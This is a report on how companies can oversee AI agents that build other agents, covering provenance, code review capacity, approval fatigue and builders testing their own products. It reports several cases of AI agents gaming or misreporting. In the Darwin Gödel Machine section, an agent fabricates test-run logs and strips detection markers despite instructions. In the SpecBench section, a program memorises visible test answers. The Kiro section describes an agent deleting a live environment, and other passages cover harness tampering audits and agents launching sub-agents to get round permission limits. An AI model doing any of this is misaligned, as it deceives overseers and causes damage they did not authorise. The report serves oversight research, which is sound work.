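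Agents can also leave much fuller records than people do. A human developer's change may follow a phone call, a whiteboard sketch and an hour of thought, but the log contains only the finished code. An agent's harness can record every prompt, command and file edit. Lu and colleagues used such records for their cheating audit. Few companies could examine 12 hours of a programmer's work in that much detail, and most programmers would object to being monitored so closely.

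The record of an agent's actions is more reliable than its account of its reasons. Reid and colleagues point out that a model's written reasoning can differ from the strategy it follows, although they still consider the reasoning one of the best available tools for understanding a decision. An investigator should therefore start with the logged commands, and the company has to store the log where the builder can't edit it.

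Provenance records need new fields for the model version, the harness, the instructions the builder loaded and the request that started the work. An entry such as "Written by the finance team's builder" is of little use if the model behind the builder changed twice that year. SLSA lets each code-hosting system decide the format of its detailed source records, so these systems could add the fields without a new standard.

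A perfect provenance record doesn't make the code correct. An expense agent can have one and still apply a $60 limit that is wrong. The record helps a company find the error's origin, and access restrictions reduce the damage, but someone still has to notice the error.

### How far the Australian study of multi-agent systems applies to builders

Reid and colleagues at the Gradient Institute published the most detailed of these discussions in August 2026. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources funded the study but did not guarantee its accuracy. The researchers drew on published research and conversations with industry, and ran no experiments of their own. They studied multi-agent systems, in which several agents operate and affect what the others do or know.

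Reid and colleagues think organisations can extend to agents many of their existing controls, including narrow permissions, separation of duties, audit trails and checks on suppliers. Other controls become less effective because agents work faster than people can intervene, copies of one agent repeat the same flaw, identities are short-lived, and messages between agents can become hard for people to understand. They examine the strain on attribution (finding out who caused an outcome), authorisation, oversight and evaluation.

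Their advice on attribution applies to builders with little change. They recommend giving each agent its own lasting identity and a named owner, and not running it on shared or borrowed credentials. In the expense example, this would separate the builder's actions from the employee's and give the built agent an owner who remains responsible after the builder has finished.

Authorisation is harder to carry over. Reid and colleagues write that if an agent can create other agents, the new ones should generally receive a subset of its permissions. This suits a sub-agent that searches files for its parent. But the expense agent may need permission to pay claims, which the builder has no reason to hold. Under a strict subset rule, the company would have to give the builder payment rights just to pass them on. It would be safer for a person or a separate system to grant the built agent's permissions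 directly, after approval.

Reid and colleagues also describe how an agent can get round a limit by launching another agent that has the missing permission. They write that this can happen only in systems designed to let agents start sub-agents. But a builder with a terminal and cloud credentials can launch agents even in a system that wasn't designed for it, so the risk is probably wider than their description suggests.

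To deal with abandoned sub-agents, they recommend that stopping an agent should also stop the agents it started. If a company applied this rule to built agents, the expense agent would shut down as soon as the builder finished. The time limit they also suggest would work better for built agents. The company could have the expense agent stop after six months unless its owner renews it, which would also deal with agents whose owners have left.

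One case in the study shows how agents can come to accept something made up as fact. The AI Village is a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a workspace. There, the model o3 invented a list of 93 contacts. Another agent created an empty file with the list's name, and the others took the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents spent four days looking for it, even though people repeatedly told them it wasn't real. Using models from different companies didn't prevent the mistake.

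A builder could cause the same problem by writing a made-up spending limit into a specification file. The next builder to work on the agent, or a new employee, might mistake the number for company policy. Reid and colleagues suggest marking which shared files are verified and which an agent generated. For the expense agent, the specification could link each limit to the policy document it came from and label the builder's own assumptions as unverified until someone in finance confirms them.

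The study by Reid and colleagues is already relevant even though the organisations they consulted rarely connected their agents to one another, because agents from the same builder can share a flaw without exchanging messages. Suppose a team commissions 25 agents from a builder that tends to write "more than" where a policy says "or more". Many of the 25 could mishandle cases exactly at a limit. A company that approves each agent as a separate project may treat the first fault it finds as a one-off. If its provenance records include the builder's model and instructions, it can look up the other agents from the same builder and check them the same day.

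## Can people still review what is built?

A company that traces 25 agents to one faulty builder still needs someone with time to inspect them. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed reviewers at one software company for 28 months, while the amount of code they had to check rose sharply. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set engineers a target of using AI to double their output within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed code change that colleagues can inspect before it merges into the main version.

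He et al. analysed 196,212 pull requests from 802 developers at one company. The average active developer opened 21.2 a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. By then the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-authored. It also set no spending limit on AI tools, so most companies should expect a smaller gain.

### Who did the reviewing

The company's total volume of pull requests grew 3.1 times, while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times. That left about twice as many changes for each reviewer. AI review bots took over much of the work:

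| | Before the rise | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests with an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| Median size of a pull request | 35 lines | 61 lines |

Throughout the period, people approved about half of all pull requests without writing anything (a "silent approval"). The typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month but silently approved roughly twice as many as before. A reviewer may have read the code before silently approving it, because a good change may need no comment. But changes were getting longer and comments rarer, so people probably read the code less closely than before.

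Suppose a reviewer used to spend an hour on each change and has no more hours than before. At 2.09 times the volume, each change gets about 29 minutes. The typical change has also grown from 35 lines to 61, so the time per line falls from 103 seconds to 28. Letting some changes skip human review, as this company did, recovers only part of the lost time. With the company's own figures for volume, number of reviewers and share of changes reviewed by people, each change that a person still reviews gets about 38 minutes.

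He and colleagues measured how long changes took from the first commit (a saved set of edits) to the merge, but not reading time. Before the rise, the slowest tenth of changes with a commented human review took more than about 63 hours. That threshold peaked near 114 hours in 2025 and was still around 73 in 2026. Across all merged changes, delays came back down in 2026, but mainly because more changes skipped this kind of review.

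### Do flat revert rates show that quality held?

The share of pull requests that merged stayed roughly flat, falling from 91% to 85%. This is weak evidence of quality, because the company had made it easier for a change to pass. Reverts, which undo an earlier change, are better evidence. If the bots had approved a lot of plainly broken code, reverts should have become more common, but they became slightly rarer as a share of all changes.

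Engineers might have repaired bad code rather than undoing it, so He and colleagues also looked at follow-up fixes. Within a week of merging an AI-authored change, developers were 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than after other changes. But they were also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature there, so they seem to have been busier in general, not just with repairs.

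These results are good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, which is all He and colleagues claim, but much weaker evidence that quality held. A revert happens only after someone notices a fault, traces it to a change and decides to undo it, and people who read less code will notice fewer faults. An expense limit mistakenly set to $60 instead of $50 doesn't crash anything and could remain in place for a year. Problems that build up slowly, such as code that nobody on the team understands any more, don't appear in these figures.

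Other data suggest that the company isn't unusual. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers repositories at 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. A second person reviewed about 80% of changes without signs of AI use, and the rate for AI changes was typically 8.1 percentage points lower. That gap disappears when the figures are weighted by contributor. Among heavily automated "fleet operators", the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%, or to 40% counting only repositories that stayed active. In open-source projects, according to *On Autopilot?* (2026), most pull requests that a person made with AI closed without an explicit review. Contributors with little ownership of the code got such changes approved faster and with less scrutiny than core members did.

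### Is review the bottleneck?

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) found that AI tools increased the code developers wrote much more than the software they released. The study covered more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the code-hosting site, and matched those who adopted AI tools with similar developers from a year earlier. With every generation of tools combined, commits rose by 180%, the number of projects a developer worked on by 50%, and releases by only 30%. The 180% includes the effect of agents that work unattended, but Demirer and colleagues did not measure their effect on releases because such agents can't publish a release directly. Excluding them narrows the gap slightly, to 140% more commits and 30% more releases.

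Demirer and colleagues explain the gap with a model in which each stage of production combines the work arriving from the stage before with human effort. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means that extra code is a poor replacement for missing human effort. If human effort stays fixed, a standard function with their best-fit values is

*Y* = (0.75 *U*⁻³ + 0.25)^(−1/3),

where *U* is the amount of incoming work and *Y* is the stage's output, both relative to their levels before AI. Doubling the incoming work raises output by 43%. Even an unlimited supply of code can't raise it by more than 59%, because the first term shrinks to zero and the human term remains. Demirer and colleagues call the model highly stylised. They fitted it to results for autocomplete, the oldest of the tools, and newer agents did better than it predicts at several stages.

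The human effort in this model includes much more than review. With agents that work alongside a developer, lines of code rose by 741%, commits by 109%, newly opened pull requests by 65% and releases by 20%. Much of the drop from the first figure to the last therefore occurs before a reviewer has anything to read, though some of the extra lines may just be wordier code. Between the pull request and the release, a team has to review the change, test the product and decide whether users need a new version. A team that releases once a month could also put twice as much into each release without releasing more often.

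Demirer and colleagues used public projects, which may differ from a company's internal software. Chen and Stratton, two Harvard economists, used records from inside companies. Woodruff (2026), in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*, reports that their sample covered 720,542 engineers in 655 firms. Hale (2026), in *AI agents are great at writing new code*, describes reviewing as the next bottleneck. Engineers often agree. Kerner (2026), in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*, describes a survey in which 45% of 377 respondents named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software. CodeRabbit, which sponsored the survey, sells AI code review.

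Review is probably one bottleneck among several, but a company can remove this one by reviewing less. If it skips deciding what to build, it ends up with the wrong product, and users quickly notice if it skips testing, but skipping review may cause no visible problems for months. In the same survey, 47% said their organisations relied on coding agents to review the code those agents had written, and only 14% had clear, consistently applied standards for reviewing AI-generated code.

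### Approving is not the same as deciding

People also review an agent's actions while it works. A coding agent may ask its user for permission before it runs a command or edits a file, and an employee with a builder agent could face dozens of these prompts in an afternoon. People can then stop paying close attention to what they approve, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls "approval fatigue."

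The largest set of figures comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), which reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. That alone doesn't show carelessness, because most commands are harmless. If 3% of commands deserved a refusal, a perfectly attentive user would also approve 97%.

In an Anthropic experiment, a research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work on a coding task and, partway through, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. They didn't know what the study was measuring, and they worked in a test environment with nothing of their own to lose, so they may have been less careful than they would be at work.

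Anthropic published these results to justify replacing most prompts with an automatic check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. It didn't report how long people spent on each prompt, which would help distinguish quick judgement from reflex, and it didn't follow the same users over months. It reported that about half of active command-line users had written rules letting some commands through without a prompt, and that this share was growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks.

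Claude Code users rejected 39% of the work plans it showed them, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. A plan is in ordinary language and describes something the user has an opinion about, whereas a terminal command may mean little to them. A person can approve something just by clicking, but to decide, they have to understand what will happen, know what they wanted instead, and be free to refuse. A finance manager could decide whether claims of exactly $50 need a signature, but would probably be guessing when approving a command that changes cloud permissions.

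### The Kiro incident

In December 2025, Amazon's cloud business, AWS, had an outage in a tool that customers use to track their spending. According to a Financial Times account relayed by Reuters on 20 February 2026, the 13-hour outage came after engineers let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, make certain changes and the agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment". The Financial Times' article, *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, adds that the engineers did not need a second person's approval, which such changes normally require. Employees told the newspaper that the company treated its AI tools as an extension of the person using them and gave them the same permissions.

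Amazon rejected the newspaper's explanation and blamed "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI", arguing that the same could happen with any developer tool or manual work. It described the outage as extremely limited, affecting one service in one of its 39 regions, and said it had received no customer inquiries about it. It called the newspaper's claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". The Financial Times quoted Amazon as saying that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but that the engineer involved had "broader permissions than expected".

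The two explanations of the December outage are largely compatible. An engineer's account had too much access, and an agent used it to take the drastic step of deleting the environment. Amazon is right that a person with the same access could have done this, but outsiders can't tell without the logs whether a person would have chosen to. Narrower permissions would have helped either way, and review by a second person might have too. After the outage, Amazon made peer review mandatory for access to production.

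Human approval would have taken little effort in this case. "Delete the live environment and build it again" is a single, plainly worded request about something an engineer understands, and such requests should be rare. A person who receives one a month is much more likely to think about it than someone answering their fifty-first prompt of the day.

### Ways to make review manageable

Companies could hire more reviewers or move developers into reviewing. In Eastwood's *AI boosts worker productivity*, Demirer suggests smaller development teams and more people working on the later stages. But the company that He and colleagues studied increased its number of reviewers by half and still fell behind, so most proposals are meant to reduce how much people have to read.

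*Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes RADAR, a system that sorts code changes by risk. RADAR first checks who or what wrote a change and whether that source qualifies. A machine-learning model then scores how likely the change is to cause an incident. A language model reads the code and can accept it only if every edit falls into a safe category, such as removing unused code, and its confidence is at least 8 out of 10. After further automatic checks, the change goes live without waiting for a person. Recurring jobs that an AI agent performs must also have gone 60 days without an incident, and each has a daily limit.

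RADAR had reviewed more than 535,000 changes and released more than 331,000. Its changes were reverted a third as often as other changes and caused production incidents a fiftieth as often. But RADAR picks changes because they look safe, so with a good enough risk score, Meta could get similar ratios even if the language model approved everything it saw. A fairer test would send a random half of the eligible changes to human reviewers and compare the two halves. The results do show that Meta can identify a large group of changes that rarely cause incidents, and that its reviewers can spend their time elsewhere.

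Another proposal is to have people review specifications and tests instead of code. The 39% rejection rate for plans offers some support, since it suggests that people engage more with plans than with commands. But the rate doesn't show that people find the mistakes in a plan. A user may reject a plan after changing their mind, or accept one that misstates the company's policy.

Smaller changes are easier to understand individually, but the typical change at He and colleagues' company became larger. Splitting a 61-line change in two also leaves reviewers with the same 61 lines to read and adds another approval. If reviewers behave like Anthropic's testers, they may pay less attention as approvals accumulate. Small changes help most when each is complete in itself, so a reviewer can judge it without remembering earlier ones.

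A second model can also review the code before a person does and point out problems for them to check. Most pull requests at He and colleagues' company already had a bot reviewer, but the study doesn't count the bugs that the bots found or missed. Anthropic's automatic check did far better than its human testers, although a command that destroys data is easier to spot than a misread expense policy. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked the check with synthetic examples, and it still missed 7% of them after Anthropic strengthened it. Researchers have only begun to test review agents systematically, with benchmarks such as *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026). People may also review less carefully after a model has checked the code, but none of these results measures that effect.

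### When the code doesn't show the behaviour

Most of this evidence concerns ordinary software. A reviewer who reads a payroll program carefully can, in principle, work out what it will do with any payslip. But an agent relies on a model to make judgements, so a reviewer could understand all thirty lines of a simple expenses agent and still not know whether it will flag a hotel bill from a city where the employee had no meeting.

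Reading is still useful for the parts of an agent that work like ordinary software. A reviewer can check the list of tools, the account's permissions and the comparison that sets the $50 limit. These parts determine how much damage a bad judgement can do, so they deserve the closest reading.

The amount of changed code is a poor guide to risk here. If a builder deletes "when in doubt, ask a manager" from an agent's instructions, that one-line change could affect every claim. RADAR's safe categories include updates to documentation and static resources, which makes sense for ordinary code. But a company that copied the list would have to make sure its tools didn't mistake an agent's instructions for documentation. If the provider updates the model behind the agent, there may be no changed line to review.

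Reverts would also be less informative than they were at He and colleagues' company. An agent that wrongly approves one claim in 50 keeps running normally, and the employee who gets the money has little reason to complain.

For the parts that depend on a model, a reviewer has to watch what the agent does. Suppose finance staff record the correct decision for each of 300 past claims, and the agent gets them all right. If its true error rate were 1%, the chance of this would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The staff can therefore be fairly confident the rate is below 1%, provided future claims resemble the old ones. A few hundred ordinary claims are unlikely to include a receipt with hidden instructions for the agent, so someone has to add such cases deliberately.

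Writing down the correct decisions for 300 expense claims takes ten hours at two minutes each, and doing the same for 25 agents with different jobs would take 250 hours. The reviewers don't have to be programmers, though. Someone who has handled expenses for years can judge these decisions better than most engineers, so a company may have more potential reviewers for agents than for code. It can also reuse the answers whenever the instructions or the model change, as long as the policy stays the same. Reusing answers works well for an agent that approves claims or passes them to a manager. If the agent also writes to employees to explain its decisions, somebody has to read a sample of the new letters after each change.

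## Can a builder agent be trusted to test its own product?

Once finance staff have labelled 300 claims, someone has to test the new agent on them and act on the results. When one agent builds another, the builder usually does both, and often writes the test cases too. It needs the results to decide what to change next, so a company can't simply exclude it from testing.

### The evaluate-and-fix loop

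In the conference talk *Agents Building Agents*, Graziano (2026) describes how his teams at Nearform run this loop. People who know the subject write a "golden dataset" that pairs each input with the behaviour they expect, such as an answer or a certain tool call. A program called a scorer compares the agent's behaviour with the expected behaviour. The builder runs the whole dataset once for a baseline, reads the failures, guesses what caused one group of them, changes the agent and runs the dataset again. If the score rises, the next experiment starts from the new version. If it falls, the builder goes back to the last good version but keeps a note of what it tried.

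In Graziano's demonstration, the score of an agent that started without tools rose from 18% to 83% in about ten rounds. The scorer only checked whether the reply contained the expected text, so a correct number inside a wrong explanation would have passed. Graziano also reports a rise from 67% to 86% for an agent now in production, but doesn't describe the task or say whether the final score came from cases the builder had already seen.

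His teams forbid the builder to edit the dataset or the scorer just to make a test pass. Google's lab for the expense agent, by contrast, leaves both the test cases and the grader to the builder.

An agent's test score can rise without the agent getting better. The builder may have fitted the agent to the test cases it knows, the cases may leave out something important, or the builder may have changed how the score is produced. These problems need different remedies. For example, fresh test cases expose overfitting but don't help with a requirement that nobody thought to test.

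### Overfitting to known cases

Suppose a builder tries eight versions of the expense agent that are all equally good. Their scores will differ a little by chance, and the loop keeps the version with the highest score. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) names two more sources of false progress. Each extra round is another chance for a version to score well by luck. The builder also learns from the test results, so each new version depends partly on the test set, whereas ordinary statistical tests assume that nobody used the data to design what they are testing.

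Their method, REUSE, withholds the scores. The builder can experiment freely on development cases, but a separate gate tells it only whether a new version was good enough to replace the old one. The gate looks at the test cases where exactly one of the two versions succeeds. It accepts the new version only if it wins so many of these that luck is an unlikely explanation. The probability of error that the gate allows for each comparison is

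δ = α / [*t*(*t* + 1) · (*p* + 1)(*p* + 2) · C(*t* − 1, *p*) · *K*^(*p*+1)].

Here α is the acceptable chance of any false acceptance in the whole run, *t* is the round number, *p* is the number of versions accepted so far, and *K* is the number of versions tested per round. C(*t* − 1, *p*) counts the ways those acceptances could have been spread over the earlier rounds. The formula includes this term because the builder can learn something even from a plain yes or no.

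Suppose a gate tests one new version per round on 300 claims, with α = 5%, and the new and old versions disagree on 30 of them. The gate uses half of δ for this test and the other half for estimating the size of the improvement. In the first round, the new version has to win 23 of the 30 disagreements. In the tenth round, after three acceptances, it has to win 29. Because the threshold rises as the test set is reused, a company with only 300 labelled claims will soon be unable to confirm small improvements without labelling more.

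Sun and colleagues tested REUSE by having a small language model adjust a program for classifying forest land over 200 rounds. With the rival methods, up to 20.7% of the accepted changes were not real improvements. With REUSE, every accepted change was a real improvement, and the final program was practically as good as the best rival's. The experiment had thousands of test examples with clear answers, which few companies have for an agent.

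Harness search has the same weakness. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, point out that earlier work searched for a better harness and reported the final score on the same benchmark. They repeated such a search on 89 terminal tasks with three models. With one attempt per task, the original harness averaged 67.6% and the evolved harnesses 69.7%. When a task counted as solved if any of five attempts succeeded, the evolved harnesses averaged 79.0%, but the original harness did better, at 82.0%. Most of the apparent gain from the search therefore came from extra attempts. The search did help in long games, where it beat the baseline by 80% on one benchmark, so these results don't show that harness search is ineffective in general.

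*Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* reports overfitting that was visible in the code. In early runs, the harness filled up with patterns that held only for individual tasks. To counter this, later runs limited how many lines the agent could add per round.

Even when an agent really improves on average, it can get worse at some tasks. *Beneath the Surface* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined sixteen automatically improved agents and found that all of them had gained some tasks and lost others they previously covered. One agent's reliability rose by 5.2 points although it lost ten tasks. An expense agent could similarly improve on average but start mishandling hotel bills, so approvers should see which cases changed as well as the new average.

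### Tests that miss what matters

Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, measured how much a good result on visible tests can conceal. They gave coding agents 30 large programming jobs, from a small file parser to an operating system kernel. Each job came with a written specification and tests that the agent could run as often as it liked. These tests covered one feature at a time. A second, hidden set combined the same features in the way a real user would, without adding any requirement that the specification didn't contain. The measure is

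Δ = *s*_visible − *s*_hidden,

where each *s* is the share of tests passed.

Every model could pass nearly all the visible tests, but scores on the hidden tests differed widely. The gap between visible and hidden scores was 43 to 48 points for Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.6. Weaker models and larger jobs had larger gaps. The gap in the worst tenth of runs grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in code size, although size explained only about a fifth of the variation.

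Zhao and colleagues call Δ the "reward hacking gap", a name that suggests more intent than they found. Deliberate exploits were rare. More often, an agent built each feature separately and the features failed when a test combined them. One database program passed all its visible tests but only 35% of the hidden ones. One deliberate exploit was a "compiler" that had memorised the answers to the visible tests. It passed 97% of those and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, the search had produced a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones, but dropped it because its visible score was lower.

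The expense agent could fail this way too. It might pass separate tests of the $50 limit and currency conversion but still approve a £45 taxi fare, which is worth more than $50, because it checks the limit before converting the amount.

Adding combined tests to the visible set sometimes narrowed the gap. It cut the gap from 35 points to 9 for the database job, but the gap grew by 25 points for the compiler and hardly changed for several other jobs. More tests seem to help when the agent could have done the work but had no signal that it should, but they don't make a hard job easier.

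An expense agent is far smaller than these programs, and the largest gap among jobs under 10,000 lines was 21 points. But much of the agent's behaviour comes from a model rather than code. Srivastava and colleagues' simulated business tasks are closer to commissioned agents, and there the builder's own score rose about five times as much as the hidden score.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Even with overfitting or missing tests, the score is an accurate count of what the agent did on the tested cases. A builder that can change the code around the tests can also distort that count. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) lists tampering with tests separately from overfitting to them, and describes a coding agent that acknowledged a rule against modifying tests but then wrote a new file into the test folder.

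*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known early example, a coding agent that rewrites its own code, tests each new version on programming tasks and keeps an archive of versions to build on. Over 80 rounds, the agent raised its score on a benchmark of real software bugs from 20.0% to 50.0%.

The model in this agent sometimes made up its tool use, writing what looked like the log of a successful test run when it hadn't run any tests. Sakana AI, which developed the system with the University of British Columbia, adds in *The Darwin Gödel Machine* that the false log stayed in the agent's context, so the agent later treated its changes as tested.

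The researchers then asked the system to fix the problem. They scored each version from 0 to 2 on how well it avoided made-up tool use, and ran the search for 150 rounds. One version reached 1.67 legitimately. Another reached a perfect 2.0 after only two changes by removing the markers that the detection program looked for, despite explicit instructions to leave them alone.

Zhang and colleagues hid the detection program from the agent and report that such gaming was more frequent when they didn't. Hiding the program didn't prevent the gaming, because the program relied on markers that the agent's own code produced.

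They caught the problem by reading the saved history of changes. Sakana AI wrote that reviews of its experiments as a whole showed "modifications focused solely on improving coding capabilities", although the same page describes the removed markers. A later audit of the system's main runs was much less reassuring.

### An audit of self-improving agents

Wang, Zhang and Shao (2026), in *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents*, looked for changes that make an agent appear better, or break a rule about how to run and record the tests, without making it more capable. They call these changes harness tampering. A change can count as tampering regardless of what the model intended, even if it didn't improve the score.

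They classify each case in two ways. One is the job that the affected part of the harness does. "Execution" runs a version of the agent, "evaluation" turns what it did into a score, "selection" decides which version to keep, "recording" stores versions and results, and "propagation" passes code, records or memory on to later rounds. The other is the obligation that the change violates:

| Obligation | What must be true | How the expense agent's tests could break it |
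|---|---|---|
| Measurement validity | The score measures what its name claims | "Policy compliance" is really a score for polite replies |
| Representational fidelity | Records match what happened | The report shows more correct decisions than the run produced |
| Procedural integrity | The process follows its own rules | A version goes ahead without a required check |
| Authorisation and access boundaries | Actions stay within permitted limits | The builder reads claims that finance had reserved for the final test |
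| Protected artifact and state integrity | Protected files keep their contents | Finance's answer file no longer has its original answers |
| Provenance and source attribution | Each result belongs to the right version and run | An older version's score appears under the new version's name |
| Required-set completeness | Nothing required is missing | The report leaves out the failed claims |

Real changes aren't labelled to show whether they contain tampering, so Wang, Zhang and Shao took recorded changes from three self-improving systems and had a model, GPT-5.6 Sol, insert pairs of edits into them. One edit in each pair violated an obligation, while the other was harmless but had the same location and apparent purpose. An auditor couldn't do well just by recognising Sol's style, because Sol wrote both edits.

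The auditors had two tasks. For classification, they judged a given piece of code. For localisation, they had to find the tampered lines in a whole change, which is closer to what a company would need:

| Auditor | Classification accuracy | Tampered edits found | Harmless edits flagged | Cost of the localisation test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 90.4% | 84.2% | 9.4% | $169 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 87.6% | 86.7% | 9.3% | $244 |
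| GPT-5.6 Luna | 89.6% | 74.9% | 6.3% | $8 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 56.0% | 24.8% | 0.2% | $15 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B, trained for the task | 53.5% | 83.4% | 81.2% | $4 |

The last two rows show why an auditor's detection rate isn't enough without its false alarm rate. The trained Qwen model found most of the tampering because it flagged nearly everything. Gemini 3.7 Flash almost never raised a false alarm but missed three quarters of the tampering. Even the best auditors were much worse at explaining a problem than at finding it. In localisation, Opus 5 named the right obligation for 55% of the tampered edits.

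Wang, Zhang and Shao then used Luna, the cheap one, to audit the published runs of five systems. In ADAS, a fixed agent designs other agents, and AFlow searches for better workflows. HyperAgents improves both the agent and the process that improves it. ScientistOne doesn't evolve its harness, but its research agents can edit the workspace where they do their tasks.

| System | Rounds with at least one finding | Findings per round | Findings in total |
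|---|---|---|---|
| ADAS | 84.6% | 1.12 | 145 |
| HyperAgents | 73.6% | 0.94 | 425 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 63.1% | 1.18 | 166 |
| ScientistOne | 29.6% | 0.31 | 17 |
| AFlow | 18.3% | 0.18 | 21 |

A model produced these findings, and many may be false alarms, so they don't show that ADAS cheated in 85% of its rounds. A single round can contain many edits, and any of them could be wrongly flagged. If Luna wrongly flagged 6.3% of harmless edits, independently of one another, a clean round with ten edits would still have a 48% chance of at least one finding. With 20 edits the chance would be 73%, which is about the rate in HyperAgents.

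The real effect is probably smaller. The 6.3% comes from edits that Sol wrote as counterparts to tampering, and most ordinary edits should look less suspicious. Luna also missed a quarter of the planted tampering, so its count would leave out some real cases. The paper mentions human checks on a sample of the dataset and on a sample of Luna's findings in real runs, but its main text gives no results from either, and the rates in the table aren't corrected for them. The audit is good evidence that these runs contain changes worth reviewing, but it doesn't reliably show how many of them are tampering.

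The results on persistence matter more for anyone who has to approve a built agent. Wang, Zhang and Shao traced the ancestors of the best agent in each run and counted the findings it had inherited. The final agents carried an average of 5.2 findings in HyperAgents and 3.5 in the Darwin Gödel Machine, compared with 1.0 in ScientistOne and 0.3 in AFlow. In the two long-running systems, findings from the first ten rounds were still present after 80 to 100 rounds. An early false alarm also stays in the count, so these averages have the same weakness as the rates. But even if half the findings are wrong, a reviewer who reads only the latest change to an agent won't see a problem that entered the code 70 rounds ago.

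### How many alarms would be true?

Suppose a company has an auditor check 1,000 edits by its builder, and that 5% of them, or 50, really are tampering. The 5% is an assumption. With the rates for Claude Opus 5, the auditor would find 42 of the 50 and miss eight. It would also flag 9.4% of the 950 harmless edits, which makes 89 false alarms. The probability that any one alarm is true is

P(tampered | alarm) = (0.842 × 0.05) / (0.842 × 0.05 + 0.094 × 0.95) ≈ 0.32.

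Only about a third of the alarms would be true, even though the auditor is right about 90% of the time. Harmless edits are so much more common that even a small error rate on them would produce more false alarms than true ones. If 20% of the edits were tampered with, 69% of the alarms would be true.

An auditor like this is still useful. At ten minutes per edit, a person would need 167 hours to read all 1,000 edits but only 22 hours to read the 131 that raised an alarm. However, the person may get used to false alarms and start dismissing them, much as users of coding agents get used to clicking "approve". Letting the alarm reject edits automatically would also be a mistake, because the builder would lose two good edits for each bad one.

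A second auditor could narrow the list. If it had the same rates and its mistakes were unrelated to the first one's, both would flag 44 edits, about 35 of them correctly. But the comparison cited by Reid and colleagues suggests that two language models often make the same mistakes, so a second auditor would probably help less than this.

### Does a model go easy on its own work?

Builders often rely on a language model to grade the agent's replies, and the grader may be the same model as the builder or a closely related one. The pass mark in Google's lab is 0.8, so an agent that should score 0.77 would pass if the grader scored it 0.03 too high.

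A strong model may prefer its own answers because they are better, which makes leniency hard to measure. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) therefore calculates bias as the judge's average preference for its own answers minus the share of comparisons those answers deserved to win. If a judge prefers its own answers 70% of the time and they are better 60% of the time, its bias is 10 percentage points. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) uses medical questions and compares the rank a model gives its own answer with the average rank outside judges give the same answer.

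Studies that control for quality or for each judge's strictness still mostly find some leniency towards related models. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), most judges favoured a related model more than either human labellers or six unrelated models did. In *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (2026), which tests agents that handle customer complaints, all four judges favoured their own family most, and GPT-5 had the weakest bias. *CAREBench* (2026), which tests how models respond to child-safety risks, found a modest effect among Claude, Gemini and GPT judges. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) also found the bias in two models trained to reason at length.

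*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found that, on programming problems, the bias was especially strong when a judge recognised an output as its own. This could plausibly happen when a builder grades with its own model. In all of these studies, however, models judged answers rather than whole agents they had built, so the size of the effect in a construction pipeline is unknown.

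Using a grader from a different vendor than the builder prevents the grader from favouring its own model family, but it may have other biases. The judges in the complaint-handling study were also consistently biased for or against the work of families other than their own. Using graders from two or three vendors would cancel out some of this bias, but not the errors they all share.

Self-assessment still has some value. Wang, Zhu and colleagues also ran their comparison without giving the models any test results. When GPT-5.4 picked the best of its own attempts at each task, its score rose from 75.3% to 79.2%. When it used its own judgement to redesign the harness over several rounds, the score fell to 69.7%. Choosing among finished attempts is a smaller job. A wrong choice affects one task, while a wrong diagnosis goes into the harness and affects every later task.

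In the tampering audit, GPT-5.6 Sol found more of the tampered edits than any other auditor, even though it had written them itself. Its prompt asked about specific obligations, which may leave less room for generosity than a request to rate quality from 1 to 10. The study didn't test that explanation, but asking a grader specific questions, such as "did the agent send this claim to a manager?", is good practice anyway.

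### What separation achieves

The easiest way to protect against overfitting is to keep some cases from the builder. A finance team with 300 labelled claims could give the builder 100 and hold back 200. The final test is then smaller, so a perfect result supports an error rate below 1.5%, whereas a perfect result on all 300 would support one below 1%.

The cases also have to stay hidden. If the builder gets a detailed report after every attempt, it will gradually fit the agent to them too. A plain pass or fail reveals much less. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses* goes further by adding the grading tests to the environment only after the agent has finished. A script then searched the records of all runs for suspicious behaviour, and other agents checked what it flagged but did not confirm any cheating.

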